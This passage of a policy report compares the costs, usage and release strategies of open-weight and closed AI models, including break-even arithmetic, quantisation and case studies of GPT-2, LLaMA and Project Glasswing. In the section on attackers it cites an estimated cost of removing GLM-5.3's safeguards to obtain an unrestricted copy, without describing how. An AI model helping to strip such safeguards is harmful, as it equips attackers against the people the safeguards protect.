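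At Vultr's price, sixteen B200s cost $56 an hour, and at Lambda's measured speed they would generate about 1.07 million tokens in that time. That is $52 per million output tokens, which also covers processing four input tokens for each output token. Featherless would charge $10 for the same amount of input and output from GLM-5.3, a smaller model. Handling more requests at once would probably have lowered Lambda's cost per token considerably, but Lambda did not report by how much.

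### How many tokens it takes to break even

An organisation breaks even when a hosted provider's bill would equal the cost of running the model itself. If its machine costs C dollars a month, and it reads r tokens for each one it writes, that happens at

C / (output price + r × input price)

million output tokens a month, with prices in dollars per million tokens.

At Solaiman and colleagues' prices for DeepSeek v3, an organisation that rented eight H200s for $3 an hour each would pay $17,520 a month. DeepSeek charged $1.10 per million output tokens, so, ignoring input tokens, the organisation would need to generate about 16 billion output tokens a month to break even with paying DeepSeek. The machine would have to produce about 6,100 tokens per second, day and night.

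Leaving out input makes renting a machine look worse than it is, because hosted providers charge for input too. The table repeats the calculation with four input tokens for each output token, the same ratio as in Lambda's test:

| | DeepSeek v3, early 2025 | GLM-5.3, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly rent for eight processors | $17,520 | $20,440 |
| Hosted price per million input tokens | $0.27 | $1.40 |
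| Hosted price per million output tokens | $1.10 | $4.40 |
| Break-even, counting output only | 15.9 billion a month | 4.6 billion a month |
| Break-even, counting input too | 8.0 billion a month | 2.0 billion a month |
| Output speed this requires | 3,060 tokens a second | 780 tokens a second |

Renting a dedicated machine is easier to justify for GLM-5.3 than it was for DeepSeek v3, because the hosted price is about four times higher and the rent has hardly changed. But an organisation would still need to generate about two billion tokens a month to break even. If an office worker's requests produced 420,000 tokens a month, that would take almost 4,900 workers. A programmer who runs coding agents all day might generate 10 million tokens a month, and at that rate about 200 programmers would be enough.

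Eight B200s can probably handle the roughly 3,900 tokens a second, input and output combined, needed to break even. Vultr's chart of its own measurements for GLM-5.3 has a scale that runs up to 57,000 tokens a second, so the top speed is probably far above 3,900. This is weak evidence about any particular use, because processors process input much faster than they generate output, so the speed depends on the mix of the two.

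If staff use the machine only during a 40-hour working week, it is in use 24% of the time. To break even, it would have to run about four times as fast as a machine used around the clock, at 16,000 tokens a second. An organisation that can't tolerate breakdowns also needs a second machine, which doubles the break-even point.

Cached input also raises the break-even. A coding agent resends much of the same text with every request, and Featherless charges only $0.26 per million tokens for input it has already processed. If three of every four input tokens are repeats, the break-even for GLM-5.3 rises from 2.0 to 3.1 billion output tokens a month. Cheaper hosted models raise it further. In July 2026, Mistral Large 3, which needs a similar machine, cost $0.50 per million input tokens and $1.50 per million output tokens, according to Verdent's *Mistral Large 3*. At those prices, an organisation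 paying $20,440 a month for its own machine would need to generate 5.8 billion output tokens a month to break even.

### Lower precision

Storing each weight in fewer bits, known as quantisation, is the most direct way to save memory. It loses some accuracy because it rounds each weight to one of fewer possible values. In the 4-bit version of GLM-5.3 that vLLM's guide describes, the publisher left the more sensitive parts of the model at 16 bits. This version therefore takes up about 465 GB, rather than the 377 GB it would need if every weight were stored in 4 bits. By simple arithmetic, it would still fit on four B200s instead of eight.

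The loss may not show up on ordinary tasks, such as summarising short letters. vLLM's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512* recommends the 4-bit version of that model for inputs below 64,000 tokens. vLLM's developers found that it performed worse than the 8-bit version on longer inputs, so a lawyer who gives it a thousand pages of evidence could get worse answers. They also expect slightly worse results on images. Older processors gain less from 4-bit weights, which save memory on an H100 but run no faster than 8-bit ones.

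Third parties usually publish compressed versions of a model soon after its release. Volunteers and companies had published several 4-bit versions of GLM-5.3 within about a week, according to the Italian company noze in *GLM-5.3* (2026). The developer's published test results don't necessarily apply to these versions. Kimi K3 avoids much of this problem because Moonshot trained it with 4-bit weights from the start of its later training stages, but this means the released model already includes most of the savings from compression.

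### Models that use only some of their weights

Llama 3.1 405B uses every weight for every token. The three newer models are mixtures of experts. Much of each model consists of separate blocks called experts, and a small component selects which ones to use for each token. Most layers of Kimi K3 use 16 of 896 selectable experts for each token, plus two that are always active.

This design saves a great deal of computation. A model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per token for each weight it uses, so Llama 3.1 405B performs about 810 billion per token. GLM-5.3 has almost twice as many weights but performs only about 78 billion. The design probably explains much of the difference in hosted prices that Solaiman and colleagues recorded in early 2025. Output from Llama 3.1 405B cost $16 per million tokens, slightly more than output from the closed Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while output from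 DeepSeek v3, a mixture of experts, cost $1.10.

A mixture of experts needs enough memory to hold all its experts, because the next token may need any of them. It is therefore cheap per token for a host with thousands of customers, who keep the processors busy, but expensive for a single user, who has to pay for 753 GB of memory to use 39 billion weights at a time. Some programs let a single user keep most of the experts in ordinary computer memory, which costs less but makes the model much slower.

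### Smaller models and shorter answers

Many people can do without the largest model. GLM-5.3-Flash, which Z.ai released alongside GLM-5.3, has about 320 billion weights and uses 18 billion per token. vLLM's *GLM5.3 Flash* describes it as better than GLM-5.2 at a tenth of the price. This reads like the developer's marketing, but if it is roughly right, the memory needed for that level of ability fell by more than half in two months. By 2 September, Flash had 441,348 downloads and the full GLM-5.3 had 94,403, according to noze.

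One person can run a smaller model on a desktop. *Running Mistral Small 4 (119B MoE) on DGX Spark with SGLang*, a post on Nvidia's developer forum, describes running a model with 119 billion weights on a desktop machine that has 128 GB of memory and sells for a few thousand dollars. The 4-bit version takes up 66 GB, while the 8-bit version would have needed two H100 GPUs.

Distilling a large model into a small one can go further. Solaiman and colleagues mention a distilled version of DeepSeek's reasoning model that has 8 billion weights and runs on a personal computer. Such a model can be very good at a narrow job, such as sorting customers' messages, but it holds less knowledge than the better-known large model and is more likely to fail at long or unusual tasks.

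Generating fewer tokens saves money without changing the hardware. Leading models generate long chains of reasoning before they answer, and customers pay for those tokens too. Stanciuc reports that Mistral Large 4 performs about as well as GLM-5.3 on an index of coding tasks while using 47% fewer tokens per task. If both cost the same per token, a task would cost about half as much with Mistral's model. GLM-5.3 has three levels of reasoning effort and defaults to the highest, which costs the most. Lower settings are likely to give worse answers to hard questions.

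### What a hosted provider sells

Users who buy tokens from a host need no hardware of their own. Several hosts can sell the same open-weight model, so competition should push the price towards the cost of serving it. Sina's *月之暗面发布Kimi K3.1 Pro开源模型* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro costs a fifth as much as OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra. This probably compares prices per token, so the saving per task would be smaller if Kimi needs more tokens to do the same work.

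Hosts don't always offer the full capabilities of the model the developer released. Featherless, for example, lists GLM-5.3 with an input limit of 32,000 tokens, about 3% of the million the model can handle. A customer with longer documents has to find another host or rent a machine to run the model.

Licences can also limit competition. GLM-5.3's licence allows almost any use, but noze found one added condition. A company that sells access to the model, and whose group revenue exceeds $10 billion in any twelve months, must pass a security review by Z.ai before using it commercially. Amazon, Google and Microsoft would therefore need Z.ai's approval to sell access to the model, which an ordinary open-source licence would not require.

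### The same ability gets cheaper

The price of a given level of ability can fall quickly. If vLLM's description of GLM-5.3-Flash is right and both models used the same number of tokens, work that cost $1,000 with GLM-5.2 in June 2026 would have cost about $100 with Flash by the end of August. One pair of models from a single developer is too little evidence to estimate a general rate of decline.

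Such savings apply to a fixed level of ability, but the best open-weight models keep getting more capable. In 2024, the largest Llama model needed 810 GB for its weights at full precision. Kimi K3 needs almost twice that even at 4 bits. The cheapest machine that can run one of the best open-weight models may therefore be no cheaper than it was in 2024.

People with modest equipment still benefit, because the models that fit on it keep improving. A school that could run only a poor model in 2025 can probably run a useful one now on the same computer. But it will remain behind organisations that can afford the largest models. It may be far behind on long programming tasks, where CAISI found a wide gap even between GLM-5.2 and the best closed models.

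### Who can run one alone

An organisation that wants its own machine to run GLM-5.3 needs at least $250,000 for processors and someone to maintain them. Governments, large companies, well-funded universities and hosted inference providers can afford this, but most small companies, schools, charities and individuals have to rent or settle for a smaller model. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, the processors alone can cost $1 million.

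Renting a machine, unlike buying tokens, lets the customer choose the software and the exact copy of the model. At Vultr's price, eight B200s cost $28 an hour, so a research group could work directly on GLM-5.3's weights for 40 hours for about $1,120. Far more groups can afford that than can afford to buy the equipment, though they still need the skill to set up the machine and must pay for the hours spent loading and testing. Some academics can also get time on a public supercomputer.

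Tse and colleagues list offline use and local control of sensitive data among the benefits of open weights, and Solaiman and colleagues add lower costs over the long term and a model that does not change unexpectedly. How much of this survives depends on what the user rents:

| Benefit | Own machine | Rented machine | Tokens from a host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data never leaves the premises | Yes | No | No |
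| Works without the internet | Yes | No | No |
| The model stays the same | Yes | Yes, while the user keeps a copy of the weights | Only if the host keeps offering that version |
| The user can modify the model | Yes, if there is enough memory | Yes, if there is enough memory | Only in ways the host supports |

Using an outside host reduces an open-weight model's privacy advantage more than any other. A hospital that must keep records on its own premises can't send them to a cheap host in another country. If it only needs a promise that nobody stores its data, a host may offer that, but so do some closed providers. The open-weight model's advantage is then a wider choice of companies to trust.

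Open-weight models come closer to delivering the stability expected of them, because no developer can withdraw weights that others have copied. If a host stops offering GLM-5.3 or silently replaces it with a compressed version, the customer can go to another host or load the original onto a rented machine. Customers of a closed model have neither option when its developer retires it. But the customer has to notice a silent replacement, and a compressed version may seem the same except on difficult tasks.

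Users can also modify an open-weight model on a rented machine, though this can take much more memory than running it. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that retraining all of Llama 3.1 405B's weights takes 3.25 TB. That requires 41 H100s, which cost just over $1 million at the price they use. Adapters like those used to make celebrity image models need far less memory, but they may not change the model as thoroughly.

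### Costs as a restraint on attackers

Criminals face the same costs. Tse and colleagues are right that a poor attacker will struggle to run the largest models and a rich one won't. But an attack may take only a few days, while a clinic or school needs its model all year. Eight B200s cost about $1,340 for 48 hours and $245,000 for a year. Vonk estimates that removing GLM-5.3's safeguards costs $1,200, so an attacker could have an unrestricted copy for two days for about $2,500 in total. That would deter a teenager but hardly a ransomware gang. Hardware costs can therefore exclude a charity that wants a permanent private service more effectively than they exclude a criminal with a short job.

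An attacker who doesn't mind a host seeing the requests can pay much less. AISI's complete runs against a simulated company network cost about $46 each with GLM-5.2 at the developer's prices. The larger sum buys privacy from the host. But a local machine for a model of that size costs as much as a house, and an attacker who rents one instead leaves payment and account records with a cloud company, unless the account and payment details are stolen.

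Lack of skill may hold criminals back more than lack of money. In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, Jason Baker of the security company GuidePoint says that much of the AI-generated malware researchers had found in real use was not very good, and that most criminals still lacked the skill to use these models on a large scale. If he is right, cheaper hardware will help skilled groups that are short of money before it helps novices. Cost will still become less of a restraint, because a model that only a well-funded gang can afford to run privately this year may be matched within a year or two by one that runs on a much cheaper machine.

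## Who uses which models

Broad access can mean that many people use a model, many organisations build on it, or many researchers can examine it. No form of release comes first on all three. Closed models with a free chat app have the most users. Similar numbers of developers build on open and closed models. Researchers can examine a model most thoroughly when its developer publishes the training data along with the weights.

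### People who use a chatbot

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* in September 2026. A month later, Alphabet said that Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users. Many people use both, so adding the two figures would count them twice. A monthly total is also easier to reach than a weekly one because it includes people who open the app only once a month.

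Nobody can produce such a total for open-weight models, because people who run a model on their own computer need no account with its developer. r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models themselves, gives a rough sense of scale. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) counted 61,408 people who had commented there between March 2023 and January 2025. Even if there were a thousand users of local models who never commented for each person who did, that would be about 61 million people, a twentieth of OpenAI's weekly users. The comparison leaves out everyone who uses an open-weight model through somebody else's app, often without knowing which model it is.

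Bengio and colleagues estimate that over half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably less than 10% does across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. How models are released is only one possible cause of this gap. People without a reliable internet connection can't use a closed chatbot, and they are also unlikely to own a computer that can run a good open-weight model.

Region rules exclude some people who would use a closed service lawfully, such as would-be Claude customers in China. Age limits exclude others. Anthropic has required users of its chat app to be at least 18, while OpenAI has allowed teenagers from 13 with a parent's permission. Access can also stop suddenly, as when an export-control suspension made Claude Fable 5 unavailable for three weeks, until 1 July 2026, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026).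 Suspensions and age limits do not affect a model that someone has already downloaded.

Price is a smaller barrier to occasional use. Solaiman and colleagues note that most popular models are free to try within limits. Price matters more to a developer whose product sends millions of requests. In July 2026, Anthropic's cheapest model cost just over two thirds of the average price per token on a service run by Vercel. OpenAI's GPT-5-Nano, a closed model, cost a sixth of the average, and DeepSeek's V4 Flash, an open one, cost a sixteenth. A developer with little money could therefore use a closed model, though the open one was much cheaper.

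Neither open nor closed models are clearly better for speakers of less common languages. Some members of r/LocalLLaMA complained that open models handled other languages and cultures worse than closed ones. But a company selling a closed model has little reason to serve a language with few paying customers. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds its own speech models for te reo Māori, under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that supplied them. Mozilla campaigns for open-source AI and chose its examples accordingly, so although they show that openness can help speakers of less common languages, they don't establish how often it does.

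### Open-weight models' share of traffic

Some companies, including OpenRouter and Vercel, offer gateways that give software developers access to many models through a single API. The gateway passes each request to whoever runs the chosen model. Gateway logs are a good source for comparing the use of open and closed models because they cover both, but they miss the large amount of traffic that doesn't go through a gateway.

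*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed records of more than 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter, mostly between November 2024 and November 2025. Open-weight models' share of tokens grew to about a third by the end of that period. Chinese models accounted for much of the growth, rising from as little as 1.2% of weekly tokens in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025. The gains lasted beyond the first weeks after each release, which suggests that developers were using the models for real work as well as trying them out. Aubakirova and colleagues work for OpenRouter or its investor Andreessen Horowitz.

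The share has risen much further since. The first row of this table is for OpenRouter, and the others are for Vercel:

| Period | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| May to September 2025 | 21% | 4% |
| April 2026 | 11% | under 4% |
| June 2026 | 29% | under 4% |
| July 2026 | 36% | 8.6% |
| August 2026 | 56% | 14% |

The OpenRouter figures come from *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025). The figures for April and June come from Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026), and those for August from *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026). August was the first month in which open-weight models processed most of Vercel's tokens, according to *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026). Vercel's shares for July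 are probably slightly too low, because they count only four Chinese developers (DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai) and leave out open-weight models from Meta, Mistral and OpenAI.

Open-weight models also lead in OpenRouter's latest figures. In early December 2026, the three most used models in its *LLM Rankings* were two versions of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash. Together they processed 103 trillion tokens in a week, equal to about two fifths of the platform's traffic in the last full week of November. Claude Opus 5.5 came fourth. DeepSeek and Z.ai use the name "Flash" for their cheaper models, so this traffic is weak evidence of how many people use the largest open-weight models.

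Use of closed models can grow even as open-weight models gain share. Total volume on Vercel's gateway grew 59% in July, so although the rest of the market's share fell from 71% to 64%, it still processed about 43% more tokens than in June. Developers seem to have been adding cheap open-weight models for new work more than replacing closed models they already used.

Token counts are also a poor guide to how many people use a model. If a million people each have one 1,000-token exchange with a chatbot, they use a billion tokens. A company whose software agent uses 10 million tokens per task reaches the same total in 100 tasks. Agents account for most of the recent growth in OpenRouter's token volume. They sent 79% of the platform's tokens in November 2026, up from 19% in December 2025, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026). Over the same period, weekly volume rose from 5.4 trillion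 tokens to 250 trillion.

A few heavy customers could shift Vercel's token totals substantially. DeepSeek's share went from under 1% in April to a quarter in July, while Google's fell from nearly 40% to 11%. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) reports that in June, when open-weight models processed 29% of the gateway's tokens, only about one in eight of its enterprise customers ran one in production. The two figures cover different groups of customers, but they suggest that open-weight use was concentrated among relatively few of them.

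Gateways like OpenRouter don't capture private deployments of open-weight models, such as a bank running GLM-5.3 on its own machines. They also don't capture the far larger number of people who use ChatGPT or Gemini directly, or the companies that buy from OpenAI or Anthropic under their own contracts. Nagle and Yue estimate that OpenRouter handles between 0.3% and about 1% of the market for model access through APIs. Mozilla has written that open models power roughly a third of real-world AI use and earn 4% of the revenue. Those figures closely match the 2025 OpenRouter results, but data from one small platform can't establish them for the whole world.

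The growth in open-weight traffic through gateways shows that developers want cheap tokens and a choice of suppliers. Because all gateway traffic runs on somebody else's hardware, this growth is not evidence that more organisations are keeping their data on their own premises.

### Why closed models kept most of the money

Nagle and Yue combined OpenRouter's prices and traffic for May to September 2025 with scores from four benchmarks. Weighted by use, open-weight models cost about a sixth as much per token as closed ones and scored 90% as high on a test of graduate science questions. Yet customers spent 96% of their money on closed models. For example, the open-weight Qwen 235B scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on science and programming tests at about a tenth of the price, but customers used GPT-4.1 far more.

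They then calculated how much customers would have saved by switching whenever an open-weight model was both cheaper and better on a benchmark. The median saving was 70.6% of spending, which equals $24.8 billion when applied to an estimated market of $35.1 billion in 2025. Nagle is affiliated with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software.

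The $24.8 billion estimate depends on benchmarks measuring what customers pay for, and there is good reason to doubt that they do. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 nearly matched the best closed models on science questions but not on programming. Nagle and Yue list this kind of mismeasurement as a possible explanation. They also suggest that customers may have tuned their prompts to one model, want an established supplier they can hold responsible, or distrust models from abroad. Others may not know about the alternatives, or may wrongly believe that an open model exposes their data. The data can't distinguish between these reasons, so it is unclear how much of the $24.8 billion is wasted and how much pays for something customers value.

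Evidence from 2026 supports the view that customers pay more for harder work. Developers on Vercel's gateway can change models by editing one line of code, although they may also have to rewrite their prompts. Even so, Anthropic received 65% of spending in July while processing 30% of the tokens. Among coding agents, DeepSeek processed nearly a third of the tokens, while Anthropic received more than four fifths of the money. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, which cost over eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's models, accounted for most of the open-weight models' gain in spending that month. Customers were apparently willing to pay more for an open-weight model once it could do more difficult tasks.

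Nagle and Yue also estimated that if open-weight models had not existed, their users would have spent only $350 million to $1.23 billion more across the market, partly because many of these models had a cheap closed substitute. By this measure, open weights had added rather little affordable access by 2025. The estimate leaves out private deployments and the effect of competition on the prices of closed models. It is also probably out of date, since open-weight models now handle a much larger share of the traffic.

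### What developers report

Surveys can capture developers' private use of models, which doesn't appear in gateway logs. In May 2026, the research company SlashData and Mozilla surveyed 1,494 developers around the world who were adding AI features to their applications. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports that 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones. Half used both, 29% only open models, and 21% only closed ones.

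Of the developers who used closed models, 63% ran them in production, compared with 51% of those who used open models. As a share of all developers surveyed, that is about 45% for closed models and 40% for open ones (0.79 × 0.51). Open models had a small lead when developers who were only trying them are also counted.

The developers mentioned the difficulty of deploying, scaling and maintaining open models, and the infrastructure and its cost, more often than the models' quality, which they rarely blamed. The provider of a closed API handles those problems for its customers. Hosted inference providers can do much of the same work for open-weight models, which may explain why traffic through gateways has grown so fast.

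The gap was widest in large organisations. Among 954 professional developers, the share of closed-model users who ran a closed model in production rose from 54% in small businesses to 73% in companies with more than 1,000 employees. The equivalent share for open models rose only from 53% to 57%. If a size group contained 250 developers, sampling error could shift its result by about six points either way, so the open-model increase may not be real. SlashData concludes that lack of money or expertise can't be the main barrier, since large companies have more of both. That doesn't quite follow, because large companies also tend to have stricter rules about suppliers and legal liability, which could cancel out the advantage of having more engineers.

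Use of open models was highest in Greater China and East Asia, at 89% in each. Restrictions on American services and the strength of Chinese developers' own models may each be part of the reason.

The survey covers people who build AI into software, not organisations that only buy finished products. It counts developers who tried a small model once alongside those who serve thousands of customers, and its headline figures don't separate privately run models from hosted ones. Mozilla also wants open models to do well, though the finding that they trail in production doesn't help its cause.

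### What people download

People who run a model privately usually download it first, often from Hugging Face. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) uses the site's internal records for June 2020 to August 2025, which cover 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models. Four of the paper's nine authors work for Hugging Face. The paper counts each user at most once a day per model and leaves out models with fewer than 200 downloads. Many of its results also exclude downloads of models more than a year old, because automatic software keeps fetching old models that hardly anybody uses.

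Most of these downloads have little to do with chatbots. In 2025, models that generate text made up 20% of downloads and image generators 23%. Much of the rest went to models for tasks such as sorting or searching documents and recognising speech. A company may use several of these models in its products while paying OpenAI for a chat assistant.

Most downloaded models are also small. The average size of a downloaded model rose from 827 million weights in 2023 to about 20 billion in 2025, but a few very large models pulled the average up. The median rose only from 326 million to 406 million. At two bytes per weight, a model of median size takes up about 0.8 GB, which almost any laptop could hold. GLM-5.3 has more than 1,800 times as many weights. Longpre and colleagues infer that a few well-equipped users have moved to huge models while typical developers remain limited by their hardware.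 That is plausible, but some developers may also use small models because tasks such as sorting documents don't need larger ones.

Open weights have let many people build on other people's work. Companies' share of downloads fell from 69% in the period up to 2022 to 37% in 2025, while the share of models published by individual users with no listed organisation rose from 17% to 39%. Three of the groups that specialise in compressing or repackaging models to run on ordinary machines together received over 22% of downloads in the most recent year. Outsiders can't republish closed models in this way because they don't have the weights. Gated models accounted for only 3.6% of downloads in 2025.

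Longpre and colleagues consider their filtered download counts a better measure of use than OpenRouter's traffic, which they think overrepresents models that lack an API elsewhere. That is doubtful for large models, since one downloaded copy can serve thousands of people. The study's national figures group downloads by where the models' developers are based, and they don't show where the users are. By that grouping, China overtook the United States, with 17.1% of downloads against 15.8%.

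### People who run models at home

Lee and colleagues studied why people run AI models themselves. They collected 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments from r/LocalLLaMA. Software grouped the posts into 56 topics by similarity, and the researchers chose 23 topics relevant to their questions, along with some posts that fitted no topic. From these they took the most discussed posts and removed those only about closed models or about particular hardware, which left 134. One researcher read and labelled the discussions, and the team met regularly to question the labels. The paper gives the final sample as 134 posts and 2,270 comments in one place and 124 posts and 14,813 comments in another.

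Members repeatedly gave control as a reason. One member's work had broken when a provider changed its API without notice. Others did not want to send private material to a company. One of them used a model in therapy and had to protect patients' privacy. Many resented closed models' refusals and wanted uncensored models for uses ranging from horror stories to erotic role-play.

Members disagreed about whether running models at home saves money. One had processed 8 billion tokens at home for $20 in electricity, which would have cost $400 through the cheapest API. Another calculated that an Apple computer would have to run constantly at full speed for six years before it paid for itself compared with OpenAI's prices. Both can be right, because the first calculation leaves out the cost of the hardware. If the first member's machine had cost $4,000, then at a saving of $380 per 8 billion tokens,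 the member would have had to process about 84 billion tokens to recover that cost.

Members also complained about scattered instructions and complicated installation, and one called the whole experience "a usability nightmare". They found open models generally less capable than closed ones.

They got around some of these problems by sharing the work. One member published a fine-tuned model called WizardVicunaLM but could not afford to train larger versions. Others donated computing power, trained versions with up to 30 billion weights, and shared compressed copies. Such cooperation lets people with modest equipment use models they could not have made alone.

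The study is good evidence of the reasons committed users give, but not of how common each reason is. People who gave up after a failed installation are unlikely to post on the forum, so the obstacles may be worse than they appear there. The discussions end in January 2025, just after DeepSeek released its R1 model. Complaints about weak models are probably less justified now, but complaints about hardware may be more justified because the best open-weight models have grown larger.

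### Researchers who want to look inside

Anyone with an account can test how a closed model behaves, but studying its activations requires the weights. For that kind of work, an open-weight release reaches far more researchers than an API or vetted access.

Tracing a behaviour to its source often requires the training data as well. Longpre and colleagues found that models with disclosed and available training data fell from 79% of downloads in 2022 to about 39% in 2025. None of the sixteen notable open releases that Mozilla checked in August 2026 supplied the information about training data required by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source. Fully open models such as Apertus and OLMo 2 are better for this research, but most people use other models.

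Many users of open models don't mind that the training data is missing. Some members of r/LocalLLaMA insisted that a model was open only if others could rebuild it. Others pointed out that hardly anyone could afford to, and one called a language model's source material "economically useless" compared with the finished weights. That view is reasonable for someone who wants a working assistant, but a researcher who wants to know whether a model solved a problem or had seen the answer in training needs the data, even if they can't retrain the model.

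Hardware limits how many researchers can use open weights, because companies own most of the equipment, as Solaiman and colleagues note. The typical downloaded model is small, which is consistent with this limit but is only indirect evidence of it, because a well-equipped laboratory may also prefer a small model for a quick experiment. A more direct test would be to ask laboratories which processors they have and which studies they abandoned for lack of hardware.

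## Staged, vetted and revocable releases in practice

Almost anyone can sign up for a chat app, and anyone can download public weights. Some developers have instead tried to give a model first to the people who most need it, while keeping the option not to release it more widely. They have released models in stages, vetted applicants, and kept the power to switch a model off. How well this worked depended mostly on whether outsiders received the weights or could only use the model, and on how soon someone else produced a similar one.

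### GPT-2 in four steps

OpenAI worried that people might misuse its language model GPT-2, so when it announced the model in February 2019 it published only the smallest version, with 124 million weights. Larger versions followed in May (355 million) and August (774 million), and the full model of 1.5 billion weights in November. The company's report on the process, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), describes the intervals as time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew.

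OpenAI used that time to investigate whether people believed the model's text, whether software could detect it, and whether anyone was abusing the versions already published. Four research institutions studied both the August version and the unreleased full model.

Researchers at Cornell University had people rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The average was 6.07 for the May version, 6.72 for the August version and 6.91 for the full model. OpenAI took the small final increase as a reason to publish the full model. That reasoning has the weakness that Bengio and colleagues see in judging releases by marginal risk, which is that small increases can add up. The full model scored only 0.19 higher than the August version, but 0.84 higher than the May version.

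A team at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but OpenAI had estimated in August that a usable detector would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. Where machine-written text is rare, a less accurate detector would mostly flag human writing, just as monitors for rare abuse mostly flag innocent users.

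OpenAI found no strong evidence that GPT-2 had been misused, though it had seen people discuss using it for spam and phishing. It was unlikely to find much more, because people were running the published versions on their own machines. The company acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Two master's students at Brown University, who had never worked on language modelling, then trained their own version of the full model and published its weights before OpenAI published the original. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google supplied. They argued that withholding a model protects nobody if so many people can reproduce it, and that large models are the best tools for detecting text from other large models.

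Anyone content with a copy of the full model therefore waited less than nine months. By November other developers had also released larger models, but OpenAI kept to its schedule to give the field one complete example of a staged release. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that AI researchers would need many such precedents for handling high-stakes work. Oren Etzioni, whose institute staged the release of its own model, Grover, approved of the gradual process but doubted that it warranted "all the fanfare".

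The release succeeded as a rehearsal. It produced useful research, and at least two other organisations adopted similar plans. It is much harder to show that it prevented harm, since nobody saw serious abuse of any version, including replicas of the full model. Society could also fix little between stages, because no software patch makes readers better at spotting invented news.

### LLaMA, restricted for a week

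Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion weights, on 24 February 2023. According to Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), the company would grant access case by case to researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry, under a non-commercial licence. Meta wanted people without large computing budgets to be able to study how such models work and why they produce biased or false statements.

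A week later someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan, and copies spread quickly through file-sharing networks, as CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reported. Meta kept the approval process and said the process still balanced responsibility with openness. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution thought the result combined the disadvantages of open and closed release, because the model was fairly closed to the public but open to "every malicious actor that seeks it out".

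Meserole was right about companies with lawyers, which had to respect the licence, but hobbyists had less reason to. The forum r/LocalLLaMA, named after the model, started the following month. The leak probably did more than Meta's approvals to let ordinary people experiment with a capable model at home.

Meta had checked who received the weights, but it could not control what they did next. If each of n recipients leaks a file with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is

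1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>.

If p were 0.5%, a figure chosen only for illustration, the probability would be 22% for 50 recipients and 99% for 1,000. Better vetting lowers p, but a programme meant to serve a whole research community needs many recipients.

In a June letter, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley (2023) told Meta that it should have known LLaMA would spread. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, by what criteria, and whether it had considered an API or a restricted environment on its own machines. They also complained that LLaMA would write a note asking for money while posing as someone's son, which ChatGPT refused to do. Meta had relied almost entirely on choosing the right recipients, so little protection remained once the model spread beyond them.

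An API would have stopped this kind of leak, but it would have kept researchers from studying LLaMA's activations, which was much of the reason for sharing the model.

### Who got into Project Glasswing

Anthropic kept the weights of Claude Mythos Preview and let selected defenders use the model through a programme called Project Glasswing, announced on 7 April 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists the launch partners as three cloud companies (Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services), the hardware makers Nvidia, Apple, Cisco and Broadcom, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. The model cost $125 per million output tokens, about 28 times what Featherless later charged for GLM-5.3, but Anthropic offered participants up to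 $100 million in credits.

In June the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains the choice by the potential harm of an attack, which for most partners could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that NATO and ENISA, the agency that advises the European Union's 27 countries on cybersecurity, also received access. If so, ENISA apparently got the model almost two months after the first partners, which included an American bank.

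Choosing partners by potential damage is a sensible way to protect many people with few admissions. When Apple fixes a flaw, everyone with an iPhone benefits. But this approach leaves out organisations that matter a great deal to fewer people, such as a regional hospital running old software that nobody else will examine. Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need capabilities like those of Mythos. By June it had admitted about 200, at most one in a thousand of them.

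Selection also gives companies a commercial advantage. Smaller competitors of CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks did not get access to the model. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes the two companies as a new centre of power in the industry, because access to models now matters alongside talent, data and infrastructure. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell Claude to their cloud customers, so Anthropic had business reasons to favour them as well as good security reasons.

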